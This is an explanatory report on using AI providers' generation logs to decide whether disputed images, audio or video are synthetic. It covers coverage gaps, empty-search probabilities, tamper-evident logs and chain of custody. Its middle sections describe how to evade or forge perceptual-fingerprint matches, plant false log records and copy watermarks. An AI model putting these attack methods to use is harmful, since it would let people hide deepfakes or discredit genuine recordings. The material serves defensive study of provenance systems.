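The date an image first appeared can also rule out an event it is said to show. After the Unite the Kingdom march in Britain on 16 May 2026, people shared an image of a huge crowd, saying it showed the march. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the image had been online since at least February. Other people thought it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil, but that took place on 2 May, also after the image appeared.

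The image also carried Google's watermark, but the February date was enough to refute both stories. A log entry dated before the claimed event would do the same. The examiner wouldn't need to know whether the crowd was generated or photographed, because an image that existed before the march can't show it. An early entry therefore avoids the problem of edited photographs. It would also expose a false caption on a genuine picture, if somebody had run the picture through a logged editor before the claimed event.

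The provider would still have to show that the logged time was correct and that the log entry matched this picture rather than a similar one. One picture of a crowd, fire or flooded street looks much like another, so a mistaken match is a bigger risk here than with a portrait. A logged date after the event proves much less, since people edit genuine pictures of an event after it happens.

### What a search that finds nothing means

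Two pictures of US senator Mitch McConnell show the difference between a positive and a negative result. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes found Google's watermark in a viral image of McConnell in a hospital bed, which established that AI tools had been used on it. Social media users also disputed a photograph that McConnell himself released. PolitiFact ran it through checkers from OpenAI and Google, which found no signal, and then looked for other evidence. Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading and found no evidence of AI generation, and neither did a separate forensic analysis. Some users claimed instead that the photograph was from 2023, which a search for AI marks could not test.

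Ali's experiment tested 200 real images and 200 that people had posted on X as the work of GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image model, in the week after its release in April 2026. OpenAI's checker flagged 36 of the AI images and none of the real ones. If an image had a 50% chance of being AI-generated before the check, finding nothing would therefore lower that chance only to 45%. Hive's detector flagged 168 of the AI images and none of the real ones, so finding nothing there would lower the chance from 50% to about 14%. It appears to have been trained on GPT-Image-2's images, and would probably do worse on an unfamiliar generator.

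None of the 145 images posted from April 21 to 24 carried the watermark, but 36 of the 55 posted from April 25 on did. OpenAI apparently turned the watermark on around then, almost a month before announcing it. A missing watermark is therefore fair evidence that an image from April 26 was not made with OpenAI's tools, but it can't rule them out for an image from April 23, when the watermark was apparently not yet in use. Logs also have a starting date, so anyone who reports an empty search needs to know whether the provider was already logging when the file was made.

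An empty search is the strongest evidence when the accusation names a particular system. If someone claims that Sora made a clip, and OpenAI logged every Sora video and kept the records, an empty result from a search that finds 90% of logged clips would lower the probability that Sora made it from 50% to about 9%. The clip could still have come from another generator. For an unspecific accusation, like Trump's remark about the White House window video, an empty search could lower the probability only to something closer to the 39% in the worked example.

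Some researchers prefer not to reduce a missing match to a single probability. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) proposes combining several signals using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an examiner leave part of the weight undetermined instead of dividing all of it between "synthetic" and "real". That suits a missing match well because most of the doubt is about coverage, which nobody knows. A range conveys the same doubt more simply. If coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, an empty search lowers the probability that a clip is synthetic from 50% to between 27% and 48%.

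### What limits coverage

Open-weight models are the hardest gap to close. Their developers publish the trained model, so people can download it and generate pictures on their own computers without any provider seeing the result. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) studied models for making images of identifiable people on two large sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Users had downloaded them more than 15 million times since November 2022. One downloaded copy might produce no images or many thousands, so the figure doesn't show what share of synthetic media these models produced.

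The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF points to the much wider availability of open-source video models in 2025, but warns that its totals also depend on where its analysts look. Young and colleagues expect people to create more and more content offline on their own devices.

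Other gaps come from providers' choices. Some may never keep a log, some may delete the records before a dispute begins, and some may refuse to search the records they have. Now that Sora has closed, a search for one of its clips depends on what OpenAI kept. Deshmukh and colleagues note that watermarks and signed metadata depend on voluntary adoption, so they offer no protection against generators that decline to take part, and the same is true of logs.

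Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined 1,760 news reports and linked 87% of the files in deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026 to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The percentage applies only to files that Resemble AI could count and attribute to a tool, which favors well-known services over private models, so it does not show that one provider's log could cover most harmful deepfakes. It is also a share of files rather than of disputes. The 821 attacks involved about 3.46 million files, an average of more than 4,000 each, so a few very large incidents could account for nearly all of them.

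By contrast, in the community notes on X video posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, Sora accounted for 37.2% of mentions of particular AI systems and Google's Veo for 4.1%. Grok had 39.4%, but users often cited it as a fact-checker, so its mentions don't show how many videos it made. Only about 12% of the notes on AI-generated videos named any system, and those notes may have favored generators that leave a visible logo.

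The 40% in the worked example is therefore not based on a measurement, and a single figure for all disputes would probably mislead even if it were. Coverage could be high for viral joke videos made with a popular app and close to zero for abuse images made at home, so an examiner needs the figure for files like the one in dispute.

### Searching all the major providers at once

One remedy would be to send a disputed file to every major provider in a single request. The nearest existing service, Google's SynthID.com, checks watermarks rather than logs. It opened in October 2026, and anyone can upload an image or video. Novak reports that it can identify only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that it will cover Apple's models "soon". OpenAI has said it wants to support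 verification across platforms. For signed metadata, Young and colleagues suggest research into a central or decentralized collection of several companies' stored records.

To see what a joint log search might achieve, suppose that one provider holds records of 15% of synthetic clips and that ten providers together hold records of 70%. Keep the earlier assumptions that a search finds 90% of logged clips and that each provider falsely matches one real clip in 1,000. Starting from even odds:

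| Search | Synthetic clips found | Probability after a match | Probability after no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 13.5% | 99.3% | 46% |
| Ten providers | 63% | 98.4% | 27% |

Searching ten logs together is a large gain for debunking, because the newsroom finds more than four times as many synthetic clips as it would with one log. False matches add up across the logs, but they make a match only slightly weaker as evidence. Edited photographs would also add up, because each provider's log would include its own customers' retouched pictures. The joint search would therefore need records of inputs or edits even more than a single search does.

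Searching all ten providers' logs helps much less in showing that a clip is authentic. If the search found no match, the chance that the clip is synthetic would still be above one in four. To lower that chance to 5%, the providers would need to hold records of more than 97% of synthetic clips and find more than 97% of those records.

Even that calculation assumes the missing clips are a random sample, which they wouldn't be. Someone who makes a fake for a lawsuit or an election and knows about the joint search can easily use an open-weight model instead. Coverage would then be lowest for the fakes that matter most. A joint search would still catch the many people who generate clips for fun or in a hurry without thinking about records, as well as clips that strangers later pass off as news.

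## How people can escape a match or create a false one

Someone who makes a fake with a logged generator can try to keep a search from finding its record, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can try to create a log record that matches it. Both exploit the fact that fingerprinting treats slightly different files as the same item.

### Ordinary changes and computed ones

Most altered copies come from people who aren't hiding anything. They crop a picture, add a caption or film a screen with a phone. Whether the provider can still find the record depends on the fingerprint it uses. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated screen recordings of the video clips in their benchmark. Averaged embeddings from the copy detector SSCD ranked the right clip first for 99.2% of these recordings, while vPDQ, which compares simple fingerprints second by second, never ranked it first. In a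 similar test of re-recorded sound, the neural music fingerprint NMFP always ranked the original first, and Chromaprint did so 45% of the time.

Someone trying to avoid a match can make the same changes on purpose, but the changes are visible, so a reviewer can undo some of them before searching again.

An adversarial perturbation is an alteration computed to escape a match. Software works out which small changes in brightness will move the picture's fingerprint furthest and makes only those. The picture no longer matches its record but looks the same to a viewer, so a reviewer has no visible clue that it was altered.

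### Why tolerance leaves room for an attack

PDQ computes its fingerprint from a small gray picture of 4,096 pixels. As a simplification, suppose that one bit of the fingerprint is set by adding the brightness of some pixels and subtracting the brightness of the others. The bit is 1 if the total is above a threshold. Recompression might move each pixel up or down by one level, more or less at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 64, the square root of 4,096.

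Someone who knows which pixels count as positive can push every pixel in the direction that helps. The same one-level changes then move the total by 4,096, which is 64 times as far as random changes typically would. The provider sets its cutoff to allow for random changes, but it can't loosen the cutoff enough to allow for deliberate ones, because unrelated pictures would then start to match.

Attackers can also do the opposite and force a collision between two different pictures, because fingerprints are short. A one-megapixel color picture takes up 24 million bits before compression, but its PDQ code has only 256, so vast numbers of different pictures must share each code. Nearly all of them look like noise, but a forger needs only one that looks like a particular photograph.

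### What published attacks achieved

The early attacks mostly targeted systems for finding known abuse images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker could avoid detection without knowing how the fingerprint worked internally. According to *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), that study tested its attacks on PDQ and several simpler methods, using more than a million images. By 2022 researchers had also made Apple's NeuralHash, a fingerprint computed by a neural network, miss copies and match unrelated pictures.

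Later researchers disagreed about how serious this was. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley et al., 2023) concluded that existing fingerprints were probably not robust enough for the use it studied. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024) found PDQ, NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA significantly robust.

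Much of an attacker's success depends on what they know. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, attacked eight neural fingerprints on three collections of images, one of which came from the generator Stable Diffusion. Attackers with full knowledge of the fingerprint and its cutoff escaped a match 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to the fingerprint's internals.

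One of the eight was DinoHash, which Singhi and colleagues proposed for registries of AI images. They trained it against such attacks and argued that this made both evasion and collision extremely difficult, even for somebody with the full model. In the later test, attackers with full knowledge evaded it every time, and attackers without it succeeded 15.6% of the time. Two other fingerprints, designed to have mathematical guarantees, resisted all attacks made without inside knowledge. However, one of them also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, which made its resistance useless.

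Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both escaping a match and creating a false one, using 100 registered product photographs for each setting. They limited how far any pixel could change, on a scale of 256 brightness levels. In the false-match test, an unrelated picture had to become the top match for a chosen original among 98,985 registered images.

| Fingerprint | Escaped a match, changes of up to 2 levels | Forged a match with a chosen original |
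|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 36% with up to 8 levels |
| SSCD | 100% | 60% with up to 4 levels, 97% with up to 8 |
| Winner of the 2021 contest | 100% | 87% with up to 4 levels, 100% with up to 8 |
| PDQ | 22% | 6% with up to 16 levels |
| ISCC Image-Code | 81% | 4% with up to 16 levels |

With the 2-level limit, the typical error was about one level per pixel, which nobody would see. With the 16-level limit, it was about nine levels, which would probably show as grain in smooth areas. PDQ was harder to evade than the networks, but attackers still escaped it 97% of the time with changes of up to 8 levels. The forgery figures are upper bounds because that test used a looser cutoff than the evasion test.

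The copy detectors, which are the best at finding cropped and captioned pictures, were also the easiest to forge. Their similarity score changes smoothly as the pixels change, which helps them recognize an altered copy but also lets an attacker gradually adjust a picture until it matches a target. Young and colleagues rated fingerprints as resistant to forgery. The benchmark supports that rating for PDQ and the ISCC code, but not for the copy detectors a provider would want for finding reposted pictures.

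Sound and video gave similar results. Computed changes defeated CLAP, a network that describes what a recording sounds like, on all 60 tracks tested. Chromaprint still matched all of them, but a pitch change of a quarter of a semitone typically broke the match. For video, computed changes of up to 4 levels defeated the two neural fingerprints on all 30 clips. The simpler video fingerprints still matched all of them, but typically failed after a crop that kept 90% of the width and height.

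These tests used each altered picture as the attacker saved it. Compressing the picture again during upload might undo some of the evasions, so evasion rates may be lower for files that have circulated.

Evasion probably adds little to the gap in coverage, because most people who could compute an alteration that escapes a match could use an open-weight model instead. The exceptions are people who need the quality of a commercial generator and people who use published, ready-made tools.

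### What secrecy and query limits can do

In tests by Sun and colleagues, attackers escaped a match 98.6% of the time when they had inside knowledge of the fingerprinting method and 20.6% of the time when they didn't, which suggests that it is worthwhile for a provider to keep its method secret. The 20.6% is an average, and the rate varied widely between fingerprints, with 2.3% for ViT2Hash and 73.1% for SSCD.

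Keeping a fingerprinting system secret doesn't protect it from attacks that carry over from other systems. Networks that learn similar features have similar weak points, so an attacker can develop an attack on a public network and use it against a private one. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that Sun and colleagues describe as transferring across fingerprinting systems. Kazempourradi and colleagues computed alterations on three public networks, and these defeated every version of DINOv2 in the benchmark, including one that used a secret key to turn the embedding into bits. The key didn't prevent evasion, probably because the alteration changes the embedding before the key is applied. In another test, the key did prevent outsiders from reconstructing recognizable pictures from stored codes.

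An attacker can also submit many files to a provider's public checker and use the responses to work out how it behaves. Young and colleagues warn of these "oracle attacks". *PP-Mark* (2026) makes the same point about public watermark detectors, which forgers can consult while adjusting a picture until it passes.

Query limits slow attackers down. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* found near-collisions in PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the cutoff, without using its internal design. If an attacker could evaluate a fingerprint only through a search page that allowed each account 100 files a day, 25,000 evaluations would take 250 days with one account or one day with 250 accounts. A page that returned only "match" or "no match" would reveal less per query and slow the attacker further.

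An evader needs far fewer queries, since one search is enough to check whether an altered copy still matches. Search limits also conflict with the free and unlimited access promised to newsrooms in the European Commission's Code. A provider could reconcile the two by giving unlimited searches only to organizations whose identity it has checked.

### Redrawing a picture with another model

Someone can try to escape a match by having a second model redraw the whole picture instead of changing pixels slightly. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) found that invisible pixel changes do not survive heavy regeneration by models such as OpenAI's gpt-image-1 or Stable Diffusion XL. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it also removes watermarks hidden in the pixels.

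A fingerprint could do better here, because the redrawn picture still shows the same scene. In the 2026 study, a method that compared redrawn pictures with stored originals correctly identified which of six commercial systems had processed them in 51.3% of cases. Two methods that lacked the original were right in 22.2% and 37.3% of cases, and guessing would be right in about 17%. So a faithful redrawing can still be linked to its source. However, the study started with the right original, while a provider would first have to find it among billions of records, which becomes harder as the redrawing gets looser.

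Jia and colleagues warn that seemingly independent signals can fail together after regeneration. A single step might remove both a watermark and a strict fingerprint, so an examiner would be wrong to count the two empty results as two pieces of evidence.

Redrawing a picture with another provider's model also creates evidence if that provider keeps a log. A search of both companies' logs could then find the redrawn version directly. But no provider would have a record of a picture redrawn on a home computer.

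### Making a genuine recording look synthetic

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. To make a fake look real, an attacker can hide its log record and then cite the empty search as evidence. This works only on people who give an empty search more weight than it deserves. Making a real recording look fake is more dangerous because it produces a match.

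In one example, an attacker puts a genuine photograph into an AI editing tool and makes a small, insignificant change. The tool correctly signs the result as modified with AI, and the attacker hasn't broken or forged anything. But a checker that shows few details then labels the picture for the public as AI-generated or modified.

Using an AI tool to make a small edit to a real photo, so that the photo is flagged as synthetic, would do more damage with a log than with a watermark. A watermark goes only into the edited copy, so the photographer's own file remains clean. A log holds a fingerprint of the edited copy, and that fingerprint still matches after small changes. The photographer's original would therefore match too, as would copies that other people had already posted, so the photographer couldn't clear the photo by producing the original file.

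An attacker could instead try to create a false match by altering a copy of a genuine picture until its fingerprint is close to that of an unrelated logged output. This takes more skill and affects only the altered copy. Young and colleagues also describe an attacker who prepares an item before it enters the database so that its fingerprint matches a picture somebody else holds, which would create a false match for an unaltered original. This would be hard to do through a generator, because the system's own processing would change whatever the attacker had prepared. Somebody inside the company could also write a false entry directly, which the company would have to prevent by securing the log.

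Forgers can also copy watermarks. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), someone with one watermarked image and a substitute model can transfer the mark to any other picture, including an authentic photograph they want to discredit.

### Why a false match is worse than a missed fake

The worked example in the previous section shows how unequal the two errors are. It started from even odds that a clip was synthetic. A match raised that probability to 99.7%, and no match lowered it to 39%.

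If evaders hide half of the records the search would have found, a match still means a 99.4% probability that the media is synthetic, and no match means a 45% probability. The search finds fewer fakes, but these probabilities are nearly the same as before.

Suppose instead that nobody evades the search, but people have planted records for 5% of the genuine clips in dispute. A match would then mean an 88% chance that the clip is synthetic, and about 51 of every 1,000 genuine clips would match, up from one. If people had planted records for 36% of the genuine clips, a match would be no evidence that a clip is synthetic.

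The 5% is only an illustration, and it applies only to disputed recordings. A litigant has no reason to plant a generation record for a stranger's holiday video, but may have a strong reason to plant one for a recording that would lose them the case.

If the logs miss a fake, a court still has its other evidence, such as witnesses, the phone that supposedly made the recording and an examiner's analysis. A false match harms someone who recorded a real event. It gives the court a dated record from a company with no apparent interest in the outcome, and a judge may see little reason to look further. Young and colleagues note that people already use the results of AI detectors to dismiss authentic content. A planted record would make such a dismissal much more convincing.

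### What each defense stops

Using several fingerprints at once stops an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* suggested combining simple and neural methods because attacks on one kind carried over poorly to the other. Similarly, in the 2026 benchmark, the alterations that defeated DINOv2 and SSCD never worked on PDQ. An expert who knew all the fingerprints could still try to defeat them together. If the provider accepts a match on any one fingerprint, forgers have more targets, but if it requires all of them to match, evaders need to defeat only one. It could instead send a match on any fingerprint to a reviewer, who would make the decision.

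Sun and colleagues' defense, DualShield, is unusually well suited to a provider because it has to alter the first copy of a picture that anyone receives, and a generator's provider controls that copy. The alteration is faint and chosen to make later evasion harder. To check a disputed picture, DualShield compares noisy versions of it and the original many times. It cut the success rate of attackers with full knowledge from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of other attackers from 20.6% to 1.3%.

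With this defense, SSCD missed 23.6% of copies after ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation, compared with 0.5% without it. For some fingerprints, including DinoHash, the added alteration visibly changed the texture of the pictures. At the largest attack size tested, attackers who knew the whole system still succeeded 30.8% of the time, though such attacks noticeably degraded the image. The repeated comparisons also take computing time, so a provider with billions of records could probably run them only on a short list of candidates, and an evader who kept the picture off that list would avoid them.

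If a provider stores copies of its outputs, a reviewer can detect a collision by seeing that the disputed photograph and the logged output show different things. Singhi and colleagues instead rely on encryption, arguing that an attacker who can't read the stored fingerprints has no target to match. But a customer who keeps a generated picture can compute its fingerprint without reading the database, provided the method is known.

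Storing outputs doesn't prevent someone from planting a record, because the stored output really does look like the genuine photograph. A record of the upload and proof that the file existed before the logged date help here, as they do with an ordinary edited photograph. The owner might have that proof if, for instance, a relative received the recording by message the day before. The account used may also lead to the person who stood to gain. Recordings that sat on one phone with no dated copy elsewhere are the most vulnerable.

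Restricting who can search the log keeps strangers from testing altered files against it. It also makes it harder to overload the search service, which Young and colleagues describe as a possible first step in a disinformation campaign timed to an event. It does not stop someone from planting a record, because any ordinary customer of the generator can do that.

Watermarks identify some copies that fingerprints miss. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both methods on the same altered images, the TrustMark watermark identified 62%, the DINOv2-S fingerprint identified 61%, and at least one of the two identified 69%. The alterations were ordinary, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against a determined attacker. For sound, adding the AudioSeal watermark to the Chromaprint fingerprint raised the share identified from 67% to 71%. For video, the Video Seal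 watermark passed its check on 92% of altered clips, and fingerprints added almost nothing.

Checking a watermark and a log together can also reveal attacks on either one. If a provider logs and marks everything it makes, a picture that carries its watermark but resembles no logged output probably has a forged mark. A file that matches a logged output but carries no watermark may be the genuine photograph that somebody uploaded to the generator. TrustMark at its default strength was fully readable in all 85 test images after moderate JPEG compression, so its absence would be informative in a clean camera file, but not in a copy that has been cropped or redrawn. Skilled attackers can also remove a watermark, so an opponent could argue that this had happened.

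Photographers could protect themselves in advance by using cameras that sign their pictures. If somebody later labeled a picture synthetic, the shared store of signed records that Young and colleagues propose could one day let the photographer recover the original record and its date. Few disputed recordings have such a signature now.

Young and colleagues expect even the best current signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints to all fail against a government or a similarly capable attacker. But most disputes involve less capable people. An abusive ex-partner or a business rival is unlikely to compute a collision but could easily upload a photograph to an editing app, so a provider that wants its log to serve as evidence has most reason to record whether each output began with an upload.

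## How a log could be shown to be untampered

Suppose a provider records every output and whether each request included an upload. The provider controls the computers that store these records, so anyone relying on a record needs a reason to believe that it was accurate when written and that nobody has changed it since.

### Who could get a record wrong

An employee with database access could add an entry to help a relative in a lawsuit, or change the account on an existing one. An intruder could do the same. *snaproot* (Brömme and Yavas, 2026) gives the example of DigiNotar, a company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. A single break-in in 2011 led to hundreds of fraudulent certificates, and users had no independent way to tell them from the legitimate ones.

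Software can make a log inaccurate without anybody intending it. If a server's clock is an hour slow, every timestamp it records will be wrong. An overloaded system may deliver a picture to the customer without logging it.

The provider may also have an interest in what the search finds. If someone sues a company over a sexual deepfake its generator made of them, the company would be better off if the search found nothing. In *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, Brimhall, Weller and colleagues use "false denial" for a provider's claim that its system didn't make something it did, and "false accusation" for a claim that it made something it didn't. A company bidding for a government contract might gain from falsely claiming that its system made a genuine video that embarrasses an official.

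A private log has the same weakness as a watermark that only the provider can check, because outsiders have to take the provider's word. For example, *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a proposal for recording the requests that an AI system refuses, reports that Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its moderation was working.

### How to make changes visible

Exact hashes can't find a recompressed picture, but their sensitivity to any change suits them to this job.

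The simplest method is a hash chain. The provider hashes the first entry, then hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far. If the provider publishes the latest hash each evening, any later change to an old entry will produce a final hash that doesn't match the published one. Brömme and Yavas credit the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed it for dating documents nearly two decades before modern blockchains.

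A chain is slow to check. To confirm one early entry, an examiner needs the hash of nearly every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

1. The provider hashes each entry, giving a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the pair, giving ab. It does the same with c and d, giving cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and hashes them. The result, 32 bytes long, is the root.
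4. It publishes the root.

To show that C was in the log, the provider hands over C, d and ab. The examiner hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, hashes ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. This is an inclusion proof. If somebody had changed C, the result would differ from the root, and the provider couldn't make them match by inventing new values for d and ab, because nobody knows how to find inputs that produce a chosen hash.

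Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Thirty levels can hold 1,073,741,824 entries, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a billion takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a chain, the examiner might need 32 gigabytes of hashes for the same log. A tree proof for a log of 10 billion entries takes 34 hashes. Storing the tree for a billion entries takes about 64 gigabytes, while small copies of the logged pictures would take 20 terabytes.

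The root changes as the log grows, so the provider must also show that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. If four more entries are added after A to D, the provider computes the new root by hashing the old root together with a single hash that covers the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can get that second hash from the provider and recompute the new root. The hashes the provider supplies for this check are called a consistency proof, and a very large tree needs a few dozen of them.

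Outsiders can do all this without seeing any entry except the disputed one. But a bare hash doesn't hide a short record very well, since somebody could hash every possible account number until one matched. Brimhall and colleagues therefore have the provider mix a secret random value into the hash of the account and prompt, and reveal that value only to an investigator entitled to the details.

### Backdating

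Suppose a demonstration takes place on a Saturday, and the following Tuesday an employee wants the log to show that somebody generated a picture of it on Friday. The employee can't add an entry to Friday's tree, because Friday's root is already public. They can put an entry dated Friday into Tuesday's tree, but the examiner will find that Tuesday's root is the first to cover it.

The examiner should date an entry by when the provider published the first root covering it, and treat the time written inside the entry as a claim. Publishing a root every hour would take 768 bytes a day and make the date accurate to about an hour. A fault will sometimes delay the logging of a real Friday output until Tuesday. The examiner would have to count it as a Tuesday record, because the delay looks the same as backdating.

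An attempt to remove an entry secretly fails in the same way, because a tree without the entry is inconsistent with the earlier root. The provider can still erase the picture and its details and keep only the hash, but nobody can tell from the hash alone what the picture looked like.

All this is routine for website certificates. Engineers introduced Certificate Transparency in 2013 after intruders obtained certificates from companies like DigiNotar. The issuing companies submit their certificates to logs run by third parties, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. The Go programming language uses a similar log to protect the software packages its users download.

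Certificate logs are easier to police than a generation log would be. Their entries are public, so the owner of a website can watch for certificates they never requested. A generation log has to stay private, so an outsider could not notice a false entry about their photograph. A separate organization usually runs a certificate log, whereas a provider would probably run its own generation log.

### False entries, missing entries and second versions

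A valid inclusion proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since publication, but the entry may have been false when it was written. A record that a business rival planted using a genuine photograph will pass every check above, and so will a record with the wrong time from a slow clock.

Audits can catch some of these errors. An auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, generate pictures, note the time and account for each, and later compare the notes with the log. This would quickly expose a slow clock, but it would almost certainly miss a single false entry that an employee wrote for one lawsuit.

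An auditor could also make test pictures to help check whether the log is complete. If a provider randomly fails to record 1% of its outputs, 300 test pictures give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. But test pictures from other accounts will not reveal that a provider is leaving out only one favored customer's outputs.

Brimhall and colleagues propose giving customers receipts. Before the provider releases an output, it submits an entry to the log's operator, gets back an inclusion proof and a consistency proof, and stops if either is invalid. The customer receives the proofs along with the output and can complain publicly if they fail. This protects a customer who wants a record, but a forger would not object to having none. Their system therefore assumes that the provider and the customer do not collude when the output is made.

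A forger may be able to keep a fake out of a provider's log without colluding with anyone. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories that use logging must let users control what is logged. Read literally, this would let a forger switch logging off before making a fake. Anyone who relies on a log search that finds no match should ask whether the provider's customers could switch logging off.

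A dishonest provider could also mount a split-view attack by keeping two trees, one with an entry it wants to hide and one without, and choosing which tree's root to show each person. No proof computed within a single tree can detect this, so people who hold different roots have to compare them. Brimhall and colleagues suggest circulating the roots among all users, which they call gossip, but they leave the method to others.

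Outside witnesses would be more practical for courts. Each witness, perhaps a university or a news agency, keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. It never sees the entries. If courts accepted only roots signed by four of five witnesses, a provider could pass off two conflicting roots only if at least three witnesses had signed both.

The provider could also write its roots to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. Brömme and Yavas built snaproot to do this with the hashes of individual files, and in tests it confirmed a record in under five seconds. An older service, OpenTimestamps, combines many hashes into one Bitcoin transaction, which takes about an hour to confirm, probably fast enough for hourly roots. The provider would have to say in advance where it will publish its roots, because otherwise it could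 write two different roots and later point to either.

Brömme and Yavas separate proof that a file existed at a certain time from proof of who registered it. Someone who has lost their secret key can still prove that the file existed at that time, because that check needs only the file and the public record. So a generation log's old roots would remain useful even after the provider closed. But examiners would also need the tree and the entries, which the provider might not have left to anyone.

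### Holding a provider to its answer

Non-repudiation means that a party cannot later deny or replace what it has recorded. Brimhall and colleagues define it through a test in which an adversary inserts entries into the log while a checker verifies each one. The adversary then tries to convince the checker that a position of its choice held a different entry all along. In a related test, the adversary tries to attach different details, such as another customer's account, to an existing entry. To succeed at either, the adversary would have to break the hash function or the method that hides the details.

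This makes false accusations harder, because a provider that claims a file as its own must produce an entry that predates the claim. False denials are more difficult to detect, because an examiner can hardly check a billion private records when a provider reports that its search found nothing.

One solution is an index in which a text's fingerprint determines where its entry is stored. The software computes a 1,024-bit fingerprint of each text, selects 31 of the bits, and rounds them to the nearest of a fixed set of patterns, so texts whose selected bits differ in one place often get the same pattern. It does this for 478 different selections of bits and files the entry under each resulting pattern. An investigator can run the same calculation on a disputed text to find the 478 places to look, and the provider must prove what each one holds, even if it is empty. An entry that appears in at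 least 304 of them counts as a match.

A provider could hide an entry only by leaving it out of the index. Auditors can catch that by taking entries from the log and checking that the index lists them in the right places.

In tests on open-ended writing that allowed 1% false positives, the DREDGE system found 88.4% of reworded passages from the language model OPT-13B, compared with 63.7% for a leading watermark. The gap was similar for answers to questions. Adding an entry or running a search took a few seconds. OPT-13B is old and small, and the tests do not show how the index would work on billions of pictures.

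The index also exposes the fingerprints to investigators. Brimhall and colleagues reconstructed text with high accuracy from the embeddings underlying the fingerprints. They consider this exposure acceptable because the customer's identity and prompt stay hidden. A provider whose outputs include edited family photographs would have much more reason to object.

The design assumes that the provider follows the rules when it generates an output, but allows for it becoming dishonest later. That assumption is plausible because a company that makes 30 million pictures a day doesn't know which of them will end up in a lawsuit. By the time it has a motive to lie about one, the root that covers it is already public. The assumption fails if the company plans ahead, for example by exempting a government customer from logging.

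A provider could also confirm that a matching entry exists but refuse to reveal the account and prompt. The investigator would still know that the text was probably synthetic, which is all that most watermarks could show.

### Getting the record out of the company

An intact log entry can still be damaged on its way to court. Its chain of custody, the documented history of who held it and what they did to it, starts when someone asks for a search of the log.

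The requester should send the disputed file and its hash, so that both sides can later confirm they mean the same file. The employee who runs the search should record the cutoff, the software version and every candidate returned, including those the reviewer rejected. The rejected candidates let the other party's expert judge whether the reviewer was too strict or too generous.

The employee then exports the entry. The export has to contain the same bytes that the system hashed, or the inclusion proof will fail even though nobody has altered anything. Lawyers will also need a readable version, and producing it can introduce mistakes. For example, a log that stores times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) would record a picture made in New York at 9:30 p.m. on May 16 as made at 1:30 a.m. on May 17. If the readable version leaves out the time zone, a picture made on the evening of an event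 will seem to date from the following day.

Next, the provider hashes the whole package, signs the hash with its secret key and sends everything to the person who asked, with the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures on the root. The provider could also include the written certificate that US evidence rules accept in place of a live witness. The recipient recomputes the hash and sends back a dated receipt. Either side can then detect a later change to the package. The signature shows only that somebody with the provider's key signed the package, so anyone who stole the key could sign a convincing fake.

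An opposing expert may also want to know whether the provider changed its software between making the record and searching for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident audit trail of the events and decisions in a model's life. The trail could cover such changes if a provider extended it to its logging system.

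### The signed detection report

The European Commission's Code already requires a small part of this. Anyone who submits a file to a signatory's detection tool must be able to download a digitally signed copy of the result. The signed copy must include at least a hash of the submitted file, a web address or other identifier for the tool, and a timestamp. Where technically feasible, it must also indicate whether the result is based on signed metadata, a watermark or some other technique.

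A newspaper with such a report can show what result a particular tool gave for that exact file at that time, which would be useful if the provider later changed its story. For example, if the provider's tool found nothing in May and its lawyers told a court in September that the company had made the file, the newspaper would have signed evidence of the earlier result.

The report doesn't certify that the result is correct. Its timestamp records when the check was run, which may be months after somebody made the file. The Code doesn't require the report to include a log entry, an inclusion proof, the tool's version or the cutoff. If the tool searched only for a watermark, a signed "nothing found" is not evidence of what a log might contain.

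The newspaper also has to keep the exact file that was checked. The Code requires signatories to delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, and the hash in the report matches only an identical copy. If an editor saves the report but keeps only a recompressed version of the picture, nobody will be able to prove that the report is about that picture.

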